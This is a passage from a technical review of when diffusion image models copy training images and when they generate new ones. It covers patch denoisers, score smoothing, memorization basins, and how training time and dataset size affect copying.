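If the patches are as large as the image, a patch denoiser becomes the exact denoiser, which memorizes the training set. Hunt and colleagues calculate how large the patches can be before memorization begins. Their theory covers any denoiser that computes each output pixel from a restricted observation $C$ of the noisy image and averages over the training set with exact Bayesian weights. They call these denoisers Bayesian information restricted diffusion models.

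Hunt and colleagues show that their mutual-information criterion for collapse still holds with the observation in place of the whole noisy image:

$$I(x;\,C) = \log N .$$

A single training image takes all the weight at that pixel if the observation carries more information than this threshold, while many images share the weight if it carries less. The equation gives the boundary in a phase diagram whose axes are the noise level and the amount of information the observation retains. Adding noise, shrinking the patch or enlarging the training set moves a model toward the generalizing side.

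For patches, the boundary is a critical width at each noise level. Take 10,000 greyscale images whose pixels vary independently with variance 1. A patch of width $L$ then reaches the boundary when

$$\frac{L^2}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) = \log N,$$

which gives a width of about 22 pixels at $\sigma = 5$, 5 pixels at $\sigma = 1$ and 2 pixels at $\sigma = 0.1$. Neighbouring pixels in real images carry overlapping information, so real images allow wider patches. The shrinking width agrees with what Kamb and Ganguli and Niedoba and colleagues measured in trained networks.

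The best patch size lies near the boundary between poor restoration and memorization. In an example at $\sigma = 1$, a denoiser using patches 7 pixels wide restored a training image and a test image about equally well. With 5-pixel patches, it restored both poorly. With 15-pixel patches, it restored the training image perfectly but failed on the test image.

A patch must also be wide enough to include the correlations that help with denoising, and the two requirements could conflict. In scale-invariant images, whose power falls off as the inverse square of spatial frequency, both widths grow in proportion to the noise. The number of training images needed then doesn't depend on picture size. Real photographs deviate slightly from this law, by an exponent $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 to 0.3, and $\log N$ must grow in proportion to the picture's width raised to the power $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon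 = 0.2$, widening the picture from 32 to 1,024 pixels doubles the required $\log N$. If 10,000 images were enough for the small pictures, the large ones would need 100 million. By the isotropic formula, the exact denoiser would need $\log N$ to grow 1,024-fold to postpone collapse to the same noise level.

Hunt and colleagues compared patch denoisers with transformers and U-Nets with attention, each trained on 10,000 pictures. They chose the patch widths using only the patch denoisers' own error on held-out pictures, which answers the objection that Kamb and Ganguli had fitted the patch sizes to the networks they wanted to predict. Early in training, agreement was high even for transformers, with a median $r^2$ of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on MNIST after 30 passes through the data. When they repeated the experiment with separate training sets, two transformers, two U-Nets and two patch denoisers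 all produced very similar images from the same noise.

After 400 passes, the transformers' $r^2$ had fallen to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on MNIST. The networks therefore go on to learn something that the patch formula doesn't capture. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effects of architecture and the training process. The theory also can't represent a preference for linear functions, which trained networks may have.

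Locality may have a more basic limit. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) describes a narrow stage in the middle of sampling when local denoisers must fail, although they can work before and after it. Experiments on MNIST located this stage. If photographs also have such a stage, a network needs information from distant parts of the image at some point in every sampling run, which would help explain why attention produces more coherent objects.

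### Two senses of extrapolation

Song and colleagues use "extrapolation" for any input outside the training shells. This includes an image assembled from patches that each closely resemble something in the training set. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studies new combinations of familiar parts using artificial grammars, in which large features consist of smaller ones. The number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data, so a model that learns to recombine parts can do without the exponentially many examples needed to cover the whole space.

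Extrapolation ordinarily means going beyond the range of the data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple 64-by-64-pixel drawings. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw objects with a requested property, such as circles of a given radius, and then requested values absent from the training set. They used simple image processing to check whether each drawing was correct.

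| Property | Training range | Correct on unseen values inside the range | Correct outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | Not applicable | 52.5% |

The models were right on essentially all values from the training set. A circle of radius 12.5 is also new, but it differs from the training circle of radius 12 by a thin ring of about 38 pixels. A circle of radius 25 differs from the largest training circle by about 707 pixels.

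The requested value also matters. When a new picture is within the range, the early part of its sampling run still lies on the training shells. But the network never received radius 25 as an input in training, so a run that requests it is outside what the network was trained on from the first step, when the image is pure noise.

The 51.5% figure depends on the radii tested, which were 1 to 4 and 21 to 30. At the large end, in all three training runs, at least half of the circles were correct at each radius up to 24, and the models failed from radius 27. A test that stopped at 24 would have given a much higher figure. At the small end, the models succeeded at radius 3 and failed at radius 1. The criterion is also harsh for tiny circles. A circle counts as correct if it overlaps the ideal one by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. A circle of radius 1 covers only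 about three pixels, so a single wrong pixel makes it fail.

Even when the models failed, they usually did not copy the nearest training size. Except at radius 1, they did better than a baseline that always draws the closest radius in the training set. They had learned something about how size varies, but it held for only a few pixels beyond the training data.

Random differences between training runs can decide how a network extrapolates to rotation angles outside its training range, even when the data and design are the same. Of ten such runs, four extrapolated to every angle with an average error below 2°, while three had errors above 30° near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range.

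Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not reliably improve extrapolation for any of the four properties. The encoding of the requested value mattered far more. Replacing a simple linear encoding with a standard sinusoidal one reduced accuracy on sizes outside the range from 51.5% to 7.1%.

Sethi and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar values, which is closer to what a patch mosaic does. They trained models on some of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, then asked them to generate the rest. When the training set included three quarters of the combinations, the models got both shape and colour right every time. For a fixed number of images, including more combinations helped, but including more images of each combination did not.

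Recombination can fail too. When models had to combine shape with number of objects, only 10% of the shapes were right even when the training set covered three quarters of the combinations, largely because the objects touched and merged. An unfamiliar value for one attribute can also reduce accuracy on another attribute whose value is familiar. When the requested position was outside the training range, accuracy on sizes inside the range fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%.

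These percentages come from small models and artificial drawings, so they don't carry over to large image generators. Sethi and colleagues gave similar requests to eight pretrained text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. The training data of those models are unknown, so nobody can tell which requests were outside their range.

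## When does a learned score lead back to training images, and when away?

Two networks can differ from the empirical score by about the same amount, yet one copies its training images and the other produces new ones. The result depends on the error's directions and the noise levels at which it occurs. Several simplified models show how, because their sampling equations have exact solutions.

### Blurring the data gives noisy copies

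Kaiser and Kollmann represent an imperfect network by a perfect denoiser for slightly wrong data. They blur the training set with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\delta$ and derive the ideal denoiser for the result:

$$D_\delta(x,\sigma) = \frac{\delta^2 x + \sigma^2 D_\star(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2 ,$$

where $D_\star$ is the exact empirical denoiser. The output is a mixture of the input and the exact denoiser's answer at a higher noise level. When $\sigma$ is far below $\delta$, the input has almost all the weight and comes back nearly unchanged.

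This model explains why the train-test gap peaks at intermediate noise. At high noise, the denoiser returns roughly the mean of the training set for every input. At very low noise, it leaves the noise in place, which gives the same error on training and held-out examples. It pulls inputs toward particular training examples only at intermediate noise. Kaiser and Kollmann confirmed this on a circle of alternating training and validation points, where the gap shrank as they increased $\delta$ or added training points.

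They also write that this denoiser "generalizes through random shifts", and the sampling equation shows what the shifts are. Subtracting the denoiser's output from $x$ gives $\sigma^2(x - D_\star(x,\tilde\sigma))/\tilde\sigma^2$, so

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma^2}\bigl(x - D_\star(x,\tilde\sigma)\bigr).$$

Since $d\tilde\sigma/d\sigma = \sigma/\tilde\sigma$, changing the variable from $\sigma$ to $\tilde\sigma$ turns this into

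$$\frac{dx}{d\tilde\sigma} = \frac{x - D_\star(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma},$$

which is the sampling equation for the exact empirical score. As $\sigma$ falls to zero, $\tilde\sigma$ falls only to $\delta$. The path is therefore an exact path that stops at noise level $\delta$, and the finished sample is a training image with that much noise still on it.

A copying test can miss such samples. Suppose a CIFAR-10 training image is at distance 22 from its nearest neighbour in the training set. A noisy copy of the image is at distance $\delta\sqrt{3072}$ from the original, so it passes the one-third test as a new image once $\delta$ exceeds 0.14, even though the original is still easy to recognize.

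The $\delta$ that matches a real network's error changes with $\sigma$. The CIFAR-10 model whose losses Xu and colleagues list has an error corresponding to $\delta \approx 0.1$ at $\sigma = 0.14$ but $\delta \approx 0.4$ at $\sigma = 1$. More importantly, real networks produce new, clean images, which blurring the data can't do.

### Smoothing the score between two examples

Averaging the *score* over nearby inputs has a different effect from blurring the data. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works this out for training examples at $+1$ and $-1$. At low noise, the exact denoiser $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ is almost a step from $-1$ to $+1$ at the midpoint. Chen replaces the step with a ramp. Written as a denoiser, the smoothed score is

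$$D(x,\sigma) = \begin{cases} x/(1-\kappa\sigma) & \text{if } |x| \le 1-\kappa\sigma,\\ \pm 1 & \text{otherwise, with the sign of } x. \end{cases}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how many noise standard deviations on the inner side of each training example keep the exact score. On the ramp, the sampling equation becomes $dx/d\sigma = -\kappa x/(1-\kappa\sigma)$, and its solutions are proportional to $1-\kappa\sigma$. A path at $x$ when the noise level is $\sigma$ therefore ends at

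$$\frac{x}{1-\kappa\sigma}.$$

With $\kappa = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a path at 0.4 ends at 0.5, and a path at 0.6 ends at 0.75. The exact score would take both to $+1$.

The slope of the denoiser explains the difference. If the denoiser near the midpoint is $mx$ with constant slope $m$, a path's distance from the midpoint is proportional to $\sigma^{1-m}$. As $\sigma$ falls, this distance grows if $m$ is above 1, until a training example captures the path. It shrinks to zero if $m$ is below 1 and stays constant if $m$ is exactly 1. The ramp's slope is slightly above 1, but it approaches 1 quickly enough as the noise falls that the distance grows by only a finite factor.

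The smoothing therefore has to be wide. Averaging the step over a window that extends $1-\kappa\sigma$ to each side, nearly as far as the training examples, produces the ramp. If the window extends only 0.5 to each side, the slope is 2, so the distance from the midpoint doubles each time the noise halves, and the path still ends at a training example. Zhou and colleagues instead smooth the posterior weights by dividing the exponents in the softmax by a temperature $T$. In the two-point example this gives $\tanh(x/(T\sigma^2))$, whose slope at the midpoint exceeds 1 once $\sigma$ is below $1/\sqrt{T}$. A temperature of 4 only delays the split from $\sigma = 1$ to 0.5, so they raise the temperature as the noise falls.

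Chen's ramp differs from the exact score mainly where noised training examples are rare, so it is a small, solvable case of selective underfitting. The excess training loss at low noise is the average of $(u-\kappa)^2$ over draws $u$ from a standard normal distribution, counting only draws above $\kappa$. On this scale, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 1.

| $\kappa$ | Excess training loss | Largest share of runs that can end between the examples |
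|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.13% |

The last column assumes, as Chen does, that the sampler's states are distributed like noised training examples when it reaches the smoothed stage. The share of runs on the ramp then can't exceed the share of noised training examples there, and the other runs end exactly on a training example. So a model that fits the empirical score closely at high noise and smooths it slightly at low noise still produces mostly copies. To produce mostly new samples, the model must also depart from the empirical score earlier, which agrees with the denoiser exchanges at middle noise.

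Chen also gives a reason why a network might learn the ramp. For networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input, penalizing large weights amounts to penalizing $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$, the total change in the slope of the learned function $f$. The score must slope steeply downward at both training examples to fit the noised inputs there, so it must bend upward and back down in between. A gentle ramp does this with little bending, and Chen proves that at low enough noise, its penalty is within a factor of $1+8\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the minimum among all functions with an error below $\epsilon$. That factor is 1.8 for $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the theorem shows that the ramp's penalty is fairly low, but not that it is the lowest possible.

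In more than one dimension, smoothing changes the score only in the direction in which the training examples vary. The score perpendicular to the line through both examples is $-x_\perp/\sigma^2$. This is linear, so averaging it over a symmetric window leaves it unchanged. A path's distance from the line therefore still shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, while the path keeps its position along the line. Chen contrasts this with stopping the exact sampler early, which leaves noise in every direction, as in Kaiser and Kollmann's model.

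Trained networks behaved similarly in Chen's experiments. With four training points on a line in the plane, samples from a network collapsed onto the line but remained spread along it. With training points evenly spaced on a circle, networks trained without a weight penalty produced samples along the straight edges between neighbours, forming a polygon. The edges of an 8-sided polygon are at most 8% of the radius away from the circle, and those of a 16-sided polygon at most 2%.

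### Smoothing along a curved surface

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend the argument to data on curved surfaces. They start from an identity. If the averaging window $k$ has the same shape everywhere, averaging the score is the same as averaging the logarithm of the density:

$$k * \nabla\log\hat p = \nabla\,(k * \log\hat p),$$

where $*$ stands for averaging over the window and $\hat p$ is the density of the noised training set. Averaging $\hat p$ itself would be ordinary blurring. A single Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ shows the difference. Blurring it with a window of variance $s^2$ increases its variance to $\sigma^2 + s^2$. Its log density, however, is $-x^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and averaging that over the window only adds another constant, so the variance is still $\sigma^2$.

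When the training data lie on a flat surface, the log density of the noised training set is the sum of a part that depends only on position along the surface and a part equal to $-d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the surface. Smoothing changes only the first part, so smoothing in all directions gives exactly the same result as smoothing along the surface alone, even though the smoothing window doesn't depend on where the surface is.

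On a curved surface, the two results are only close. Let $\tau$ be the surface's *reach*, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface (for a sphere, its radius). Let $K$ be the typical amount by which the window changes an input's distance from the surface. With enough training examples on a $p$-dimensional surface, the difference between the two smoothed densities, measured by a standard divergence, is at most about

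$$\frac{K(p+1)}{\tau},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires that the window never change the distance by more than $\tau/96$.

This condition is very restrictive for images. A Gaussian window of width $s$ in 4,096 dimensions has $K \approx 64s$, so $s$ would have to be below about $\tau/6{,}000$. Even then, the window would satisfy the condition only approximately, because a Gaussian has unbounded tails. Such a window is far too narrow to bridge the gaps between training photographs. A window that extends mainly along the surface has a small $K$ and can be much wider, but building one requires knowing the surface.

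Farghly and colleagues show in small examples that the smoothing window determines which surface the samples fill. When the training points lay on a wavy circle, light smoothing preserved the waves, heavier smoothing produced a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing drew all the samples to the centre. As smoothing increased, the error on new points from a circle fell and then rose.

Farghly and colleagues also used 100 images of the digit 4 from MNIST, each compressed to 32 numbers. Smoothing the score produced new, readable 4s, while blurring the training set enough to produce equally new images made the digits worse. In pixel space, smoothing in all directions mixed training images into a blur, and FID rose steeply. Smoothing with windows aligned to a known curve of images reduced this problem. They conclude that smoothing alone may not explain how diffusion models generalize on highly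 curved image surfaces, and that something else, such as the network's architecture, must adapt the smoothing to the images.

### Networks with the smallest weights

Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, analyze a network directly instead of assuming a form of smoothing. They study the denoiser with the smallest weights among all one-hidden-layer networks that return each training example $x_n$ for every input within a radius $\rho$ of it. They can write down this network when one training example is at the origin and the others are at right angles to each other.

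The network then treats each training direction separately. Let $z$ be the input's coordinate along the direction of $x_n$, and $L$ the length of $x_n$. The output's coordinate is 0 if $z$ is below $\rho$, $L$ if $z$ is above $L-\rho$, and

$$\frac{L\,(z-\rho)}{L-2\rho}$$

in between. In directions that contain no training example, the output is zero. With $L = 2$ and $\rho = \kappa\sigma$, this is Chen's ramp shifted by 1, so each coordinate follows the solution for two points on a line.

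The possible endpoints form a box whose corners are all the sums of distinct training examples. With two directions, the corners are the origin, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$, and all but the last are training examples. With 30 directions, only 31 of the roughly one billion corners are training examples. If $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to the noise, the ramp solution gives the following conditions at the start of the low-noise stage.

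| Coordinates along the training directions | Where the run ends |
|---|---|
| All below $\rho$ or above $L-\rho$, with at most one above | A training example |
| All below $\rho$ or above $L-\rho$, with two or more above | A sum of training examples |
| At least one strictly between $\rho$ and $L-\rho$ | A point that is not a corner |

Using an approximation for small $\rho$, Zeno and colleagues prove that where a run ends depends on its starting noise. If the point on the box nearest the start is a corner, the run ends at that corner. Otherwise, it ends at the nearest corner if the starting noise level is above a threshold, and elsewhere on the box's boundary if it is below. They attribute the endpoints away from the corners to early stopping, because the noise reaches zero before the path reaches a corner. If the sampler keeps applying the denoiser for one fixed noise level, the slope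 on the ramp stays above 1 and the path always drifts to a corner.

Zeno and colleagues trained networks in 30 dimensions to fit the training data almost exactly with small weights, and tested whether sums of training examples were stable. Starting from each sum, they applied a single low-noise denoiser ten times. The result stayed near the sum for 98.6% of pairs, about 83% of triples and 25% of quadruples. The theory predicts that all of these sums are stable, and they attribute the shortfall to small deviations of the trained networks from the ideal one.

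Full sampling runs ended at training examples more often than at sums, even though there are vastly more sums. At high noise, the denoiser pulls every path toward the mean of the training set. With 31 training examples, the mean is only 1/31 of the way along each direction, so few coordinates end up at the far end of the box. Runs ended at sums only when the networks had a weight penalty. Without it, all the runs that reached the box ended at training examples or elsewhere on its boundary.

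The theorem gives exact conditions for copying, but its assumptions are far from realistic for image models. It assumes that the network returns the training example at every point in a solid ball, whereas noised images in high dimensions occupy only a thin shell. Zeno and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also compare sums of training examples with Stable Diffusion's mixtures of foregrounds and backgrounds, but adding the pixels of two photographs does not produce such a mixture.

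### Error bounds and coarse scores

Li, Lin and Yu (2026) take a more general approach in *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models*. They bound how far any error can move a sample from the training set, for a family of generators that includes diffusion and flow matching. They write each sample as a training example plus an error from taking finite steps, an error from the learned field and, for samplers that add noise, a Gaussian term.

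With the exact field and a standard schedule with step size $h$, the distance from a $d$-dimensional sample to the training set is of order $\sqrt{h}\,(1+\sqrt{d})$ with high probability. For 100 steps in 4,096 dimensions, this is 6.5 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Taking fewer steps can therefore make copies less exact, but the added error does not move the sample toward other realistic images.

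For a learned field, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\Gamma\,\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average squared error on noised training examples. This term assumes that the probability density of the sampler's states is never more than $\Gamma$ times that of noised training examples. Li and colleagues conclude that a small training error keeps samples near the training set.

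That conclusion fails when the sampler leaves the training shells, which is the situation that selective underfitting describes and the assumption excludes. Noised training images almost never lie as far as 1.1 times the shell radius from their source. Any sampler of new images must reliably reach inputs that far away, so its $\Gamma$ is above $10^{17}$ in 4,096 dimensions. The error term then exceeds 300 million times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, and the theorem places no useful limit on the distance.

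Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, instead ask how an inaccurate score could still give good new samples. They assume that the data lie on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface and divide sampling into two stages. Above a fixed noise level, the noised training set is a good substitute for the noised population, so fitting the empirical score does no harm. Below that level, the network only has to move each input to the nearest point on the surface. A coarse score can do this without capturing how probability varies along the surface.

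They measure success by *coverage* at a resolution $\delta$. A distribution has coverage if every patch of the surface with radius $\delta$ receives at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The training set alone achieves this only for $\delta$ of order $N^{-1/k}$, because smaller patches may contain no examples. Shen and colleagues prove that the two-stage sampler comes close to a distribution with coverage at

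$$\delta \approx N^{-\beta/4k},$$

where $\beta$ counts how many times one can differentiate the surface. This is finer than the training set if $\beta$ is greater than 4. For 1.28 million examples on a 20-dimensional surface, and ignoring constants, the resolution is 0.50 for the training set and 0.25 for the sampler with $\beta = 8$.

The ignored constants are probably enormous for images. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of level $\sigma$ moves a point about $64\sigma$ away from a surface. Unless the surface lies in a much smaller flat subspace, $\sigma$ must be below about $\tau/64$ for the noised point to have a unique nearest point on the surface. For the noised training set to resemble the noised population at that noise level, the training examples must be about $\sigma$ apart along the surface. On a 20-dimensional surface about $\tau$ across, that takes about $64^{20}$, or $10^{36}$, examples.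 The theorem shows that learning a surface can be easier than learning a distribution, but it does not explain why a million photographs are enough.

### Why one model both copies and creates

These results treat the training set as uniformly spaced or describe it only by its number of examples. Real training sets have crowded and sparse regions, and *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a criterion that can give a different answer in each region. The derivation treats the noised training set as a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small Gaussian bump on each training example and adds the bumps up. To simplify the calculation, it replaces the bumps with solid balls.

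Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a random draw from the population falls within the ball's radius of the point $x$. The chance that none of the $N$ training examples does so is

$$(1-p_{\text{in}}(x))^N \approx e^{-N p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

For data of high dimension $d$, if $N = e^{\alpha d}$ and $p_{\text{in}}(x) = e^{\nu(x)d}$, the expected number of training examples near $x$ is $e^{(\alpha+\nu(x))d}$. As $d$ grows, this number goes to infinity if $\nu(x) > -\alpha$, and the estimate at $x$ converges to a local average of the true density. If $\nu(x) < -\alpha$, the number goes to zero, and the estimate at $x$ is almost certainly zero. In such a region, the estimate places probability only on isolated balls around the few training examples there. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* calls the first kind of region generalizing and the second memorizing.

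By itself, this describes only the noised training set, and a sampler that follows the exact score to zero noise copies training examples in both kinds of region. It matters for trained networks because they usually depart from the exact score at lower noise. A run that departs where many balls overlap is not yet tied to one training example, while a run in an isolated ball is already close to a single example and is likely to end there.

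The theory predicts a sudden switch to copying as the data become sparser, but in trained networks copying increases gradually. The number of dimensions may explain part of this difference. Increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about $5\times10^{17}$ in 4,096 independent dimensions, but by only 1.22 in 20. In 4,096 dimensions, a tiny difference in spacing can therefore turn an empty neighbourhood into a crowded one. If images vary in relatively few directions, most of them will have neighbourhoods that are neither crowded nor empty.

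Sparse training images look more copied because of the network, not because of how the copying test compares distances to neighbours. The researchers applied the same distance measure to held-out CIFAR-10 images and to generated ones. The measure rose clearly with sparsity for generated images but hardly changed for held-out images.

They then compared whole classes. In a mixture of classes, the class that is densest around a point determines whether the score there leads back to training images, so more varied classes should be copied more. CIFAR-10's airplanes and ships are less varied than its cars and trucks, probably because most have a blue background, and the networks copied them less. Among celebrity portraits, those with hats were more varied and were copied more often than those without. When the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures together,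 the networks copied the digits less. All three comparisons agree with the prediction, but they are correlations, and varied classes may differ from uniform ones in other ways.

The theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from a population with a smooth density. Duplicated images don't fit this assumption, so they seem to contradict the criterion. Models copy them more often than other images, even though they have the closest possible neighbours. If one picture makes up a noticeable share of the population, a model that reproduces it represents that population accurately, even if the copy is unwelcome for copyright or privacy reasons.

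### Memorization basins

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* defines when a particular run can no longer avoid copying, given a fixed network, sampler and sequence of steps. Suppose someone may push the state by up to a chosen distance after each remaining step. The state is in a *memorization basin* if every permitted sequence of pushes still leads to a copy of some training image.

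The definition implies that basins are absorbing, meaning that a run can't leave one after entering it. If a later state had an escape route, the earlier state would have one too, because one could follow the run to the later state and escape from there. Switching from one training image to another does not count as an escape.

The moment when a run becomes committed to a copy depends on the size of the permitted push. If no push is allowed, the starting noise determines the output of a deterministic sampler, so every run that ends in a copy is in the basin from the start. Allowing larger pushes shrinks the basin and delays entry.

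Trying every sequence of pushes is impossible, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of entry. They trained a U-Net on 4,096 CelebA images and measured how strongly its noise prediction responded to small input changes in each direction. Partway through sampling, the response in one direction became dominant, and the others later caught up. Both changes were stronger in runs that ended in copies. After one direction became dominant, those runs also became less sensitive to disturbance, and pushes designed to prevent copying gradually stopped working.

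The two-point example may explain this. Between two training images, the exact denoiser's output switches from one to the other over a short distance, so the network responds strongly to movement along the line joining them. Once one image dominates, the denoiser returns that image for every nearby input, and the noise prediction responds equally in all directions. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in runs that produced new images, so it indicates a tendency to copy but does not prove that a run has entered a basin.

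A network can have basins that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) define "basin" more loosely, as the set of inputs that flow to a local peak of the learned density. They measured how strongly the learned score points inward around an image, and how much noise one can add before a deterministic sampler no longer returns to it. Both measures separated training images from held-out images before the networks generated any copies of training images.

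*Cyclic denoising* adds a moderate amount of noise to a generated image, denoises it, and repeats. In a network trained on CelebA that copied training images in at most 0.1% of ordinary runs, 500 cycles raised the share of copies above 30%. The method also recovered training images from CelebA and CIFAR-10 networks whose ordinary samples contained none.

The rise to 30% is stronger evidence of memorization than a noised training image returning to itself, which would also happen with a good model of the population. With the exact population score, each cycle leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so repeated cycles would produce no more copies than ordinary sampling. The rise therefore shows that the learned score contains information about particular training images. Users may still not see those images, because ordinary runs start from pure noise and rarely enter the basins.

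Verma and colleagues also prove that the exact empirical score keeps returning to the same image. If a cycle starts at training image $x_i$, adds noise of level $\sigma$ and uses an exact sampler with random steps, the probability that it ends anywhere else is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each term is half the overlap between the noised versions of two images. With 1,000 images that are all 22 apart, the bound is about 0.00013 per cycle at $\sigma = 2$, so a run has at least a 93% chance of staying at the same image for 500 cycles. At $\sigma = 3$ the bound is 0.6 per cycle, which is too large to guarantee that a run stays at one image for long.

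Cyclic denoising, which repeatedly adds noise to an image and removes it with a trained network, sometimes settled on stable images that matched no single training image. Verma and colleagues call these degenerate attractors and found them mostly early in training. A stable image is therefore not necessarily memorized, and identifying a copy still requires comparing it with the training set.

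## How do training time, dataset size and model size matter?

A network that copies training images at the end of a long run may have produced new images for most of it. The *memorization time* is the number of training steps after which copies begin to appear, and *early stopping* means ending training before then. Verma and colleagues could tell training images from held-out ones before their networks generated any copies, so memorization builds up before copies appear in the samples.

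### Two training timescales

In *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 32-by-32-pixel greyscale CelebA faces. At many points during training, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID and counted copies with the one-third test. For a network with 4 million weights, the FID levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of training set size. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps for each image in the training set. The table applies these two rules to four training sets.

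| Training images | Good samples from step | Copies from step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 | No window |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 98 |

With fewer than about 330 training images, the model starts copying them before it produces good samples, so no stopping point gives samples that are both new and good. Above that, doubling the training set doubles the memorization time. The last row, for 32,768 faces, is the least certain because the losses on training and held-out images were still close together after 11 million steps.

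The batches contained 512 images for all but the smallest training sets, so 300 steps per image amounts to about 154,000 passes through the data at every size. But the number of times a network has seen an image does not alone determine when it starts to copy it. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each network saw each image once per step, the memorization time still grew in proportion to the number of images.

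Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear growth. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures for 262,144 steps. Training and validation losses fell together, then separated, and copies increased from about that point. The number of steps before the losses separated was roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, the networks with the smallest sets produced only copies, while 1% of the pictures produced by the network with 16,384 training pictures were copies. When its training was stopped early, that network had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies.

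The linear law also held for text. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model that fills in masked characters on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages. The training time before it began to reproduce passages was proportional to the number of passages in the set.

The number of training steps per image needed for copying varies widely between set-ups. Favero and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 set needed at most 16, against 300 in the CelebA experiments. Bonnaire and colleagues report that Adam, the usual optimizer, needs far fewer steps than the plain gradient descent with momentum used in their main experiments. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, 16 steps per image would mean about 20 million steps and 300 would mean 384 million, while the default run of Song and colleagues has 400,000. The ImageNet estimates are extrapolated from experiments on at most 33,000 images, but they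 suggest that ordinary training ends long before widespread copying would begin.

### Why more data delays copying

Bonnaire and colleagues derive both timescales from a network simple enough to solve, trained at one fixed noise level:

$$s_A(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,A\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{Wz}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The matrix $W$ is random and fixed. It maps the $d$-dimensional input to $p$ random features, and the network applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$ to them. Training changes only the output weights $A$, so the loss is quadratic in $A$ and gradient descent has an exact solution.

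That solution depends on the $p \times p$ matrix $U$, the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over noised training examples. Along an eigenvector of $U$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance to the final weights after training time $\tau$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(-2\sigma_t^2\,\frac{d}{p}\,\lambda\,\tau\right).$$

The network therefore learns this component in a time of about $p/(d\,\sigma_t^2\lambda)$, so it learns components with large eigenvalues first. When there are many more features than training examples, and many more examples than dimensions, the eigenvalues form separate groups. The table gives their sizes for $d = 100$, $n = 800$ and $p = 6{,}400$.

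| Number of eigenvectors | Typical eigenvalue | Learning time | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ = 100 | $p/d$ | $1/\sigma_t^2$ | Training and test loss both fall |
| $n$ = 800 | $p/n$ | $n/(d\,\sigma_t^2)$ | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
| The other 5,500 | Constant | Irrelevant | None |

The $d$ largest eigenvalues depend only on the population covariance, so any large sample gives the same ones. The next $n$ depend on the particular training examples. These take $n/d$ times as long to learn as the first group, so the window between learning the two widens as $n$ grows.

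An intuitive reason is that each of the $n$ training examples contributes only $1/n$ of the loss. The gradient for a correction that helps with a single example therefore shrinks as the training set grows, while the gradient for one that helps with all examples does not. This holds even if every step uses the whole training set, which is consistent with the control experiment.

Real networks do not have such a clean split, but Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar order of learning. At low noise the empirical score changes abruptly between training images, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before abrupt ones.

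### Can a network be too small to copy?

Another explanation for novelty is that the network lacks the capacity to represent the empirical score. Suppose the population consists of 8 round Gaussian clusters and the denoiser is a weighted average of $K$ stored points. Eight points are enough for the population, whatever the size of the training set, but the empirical denoiser needs one per training example, or 10,000 points for 10,000 examples.

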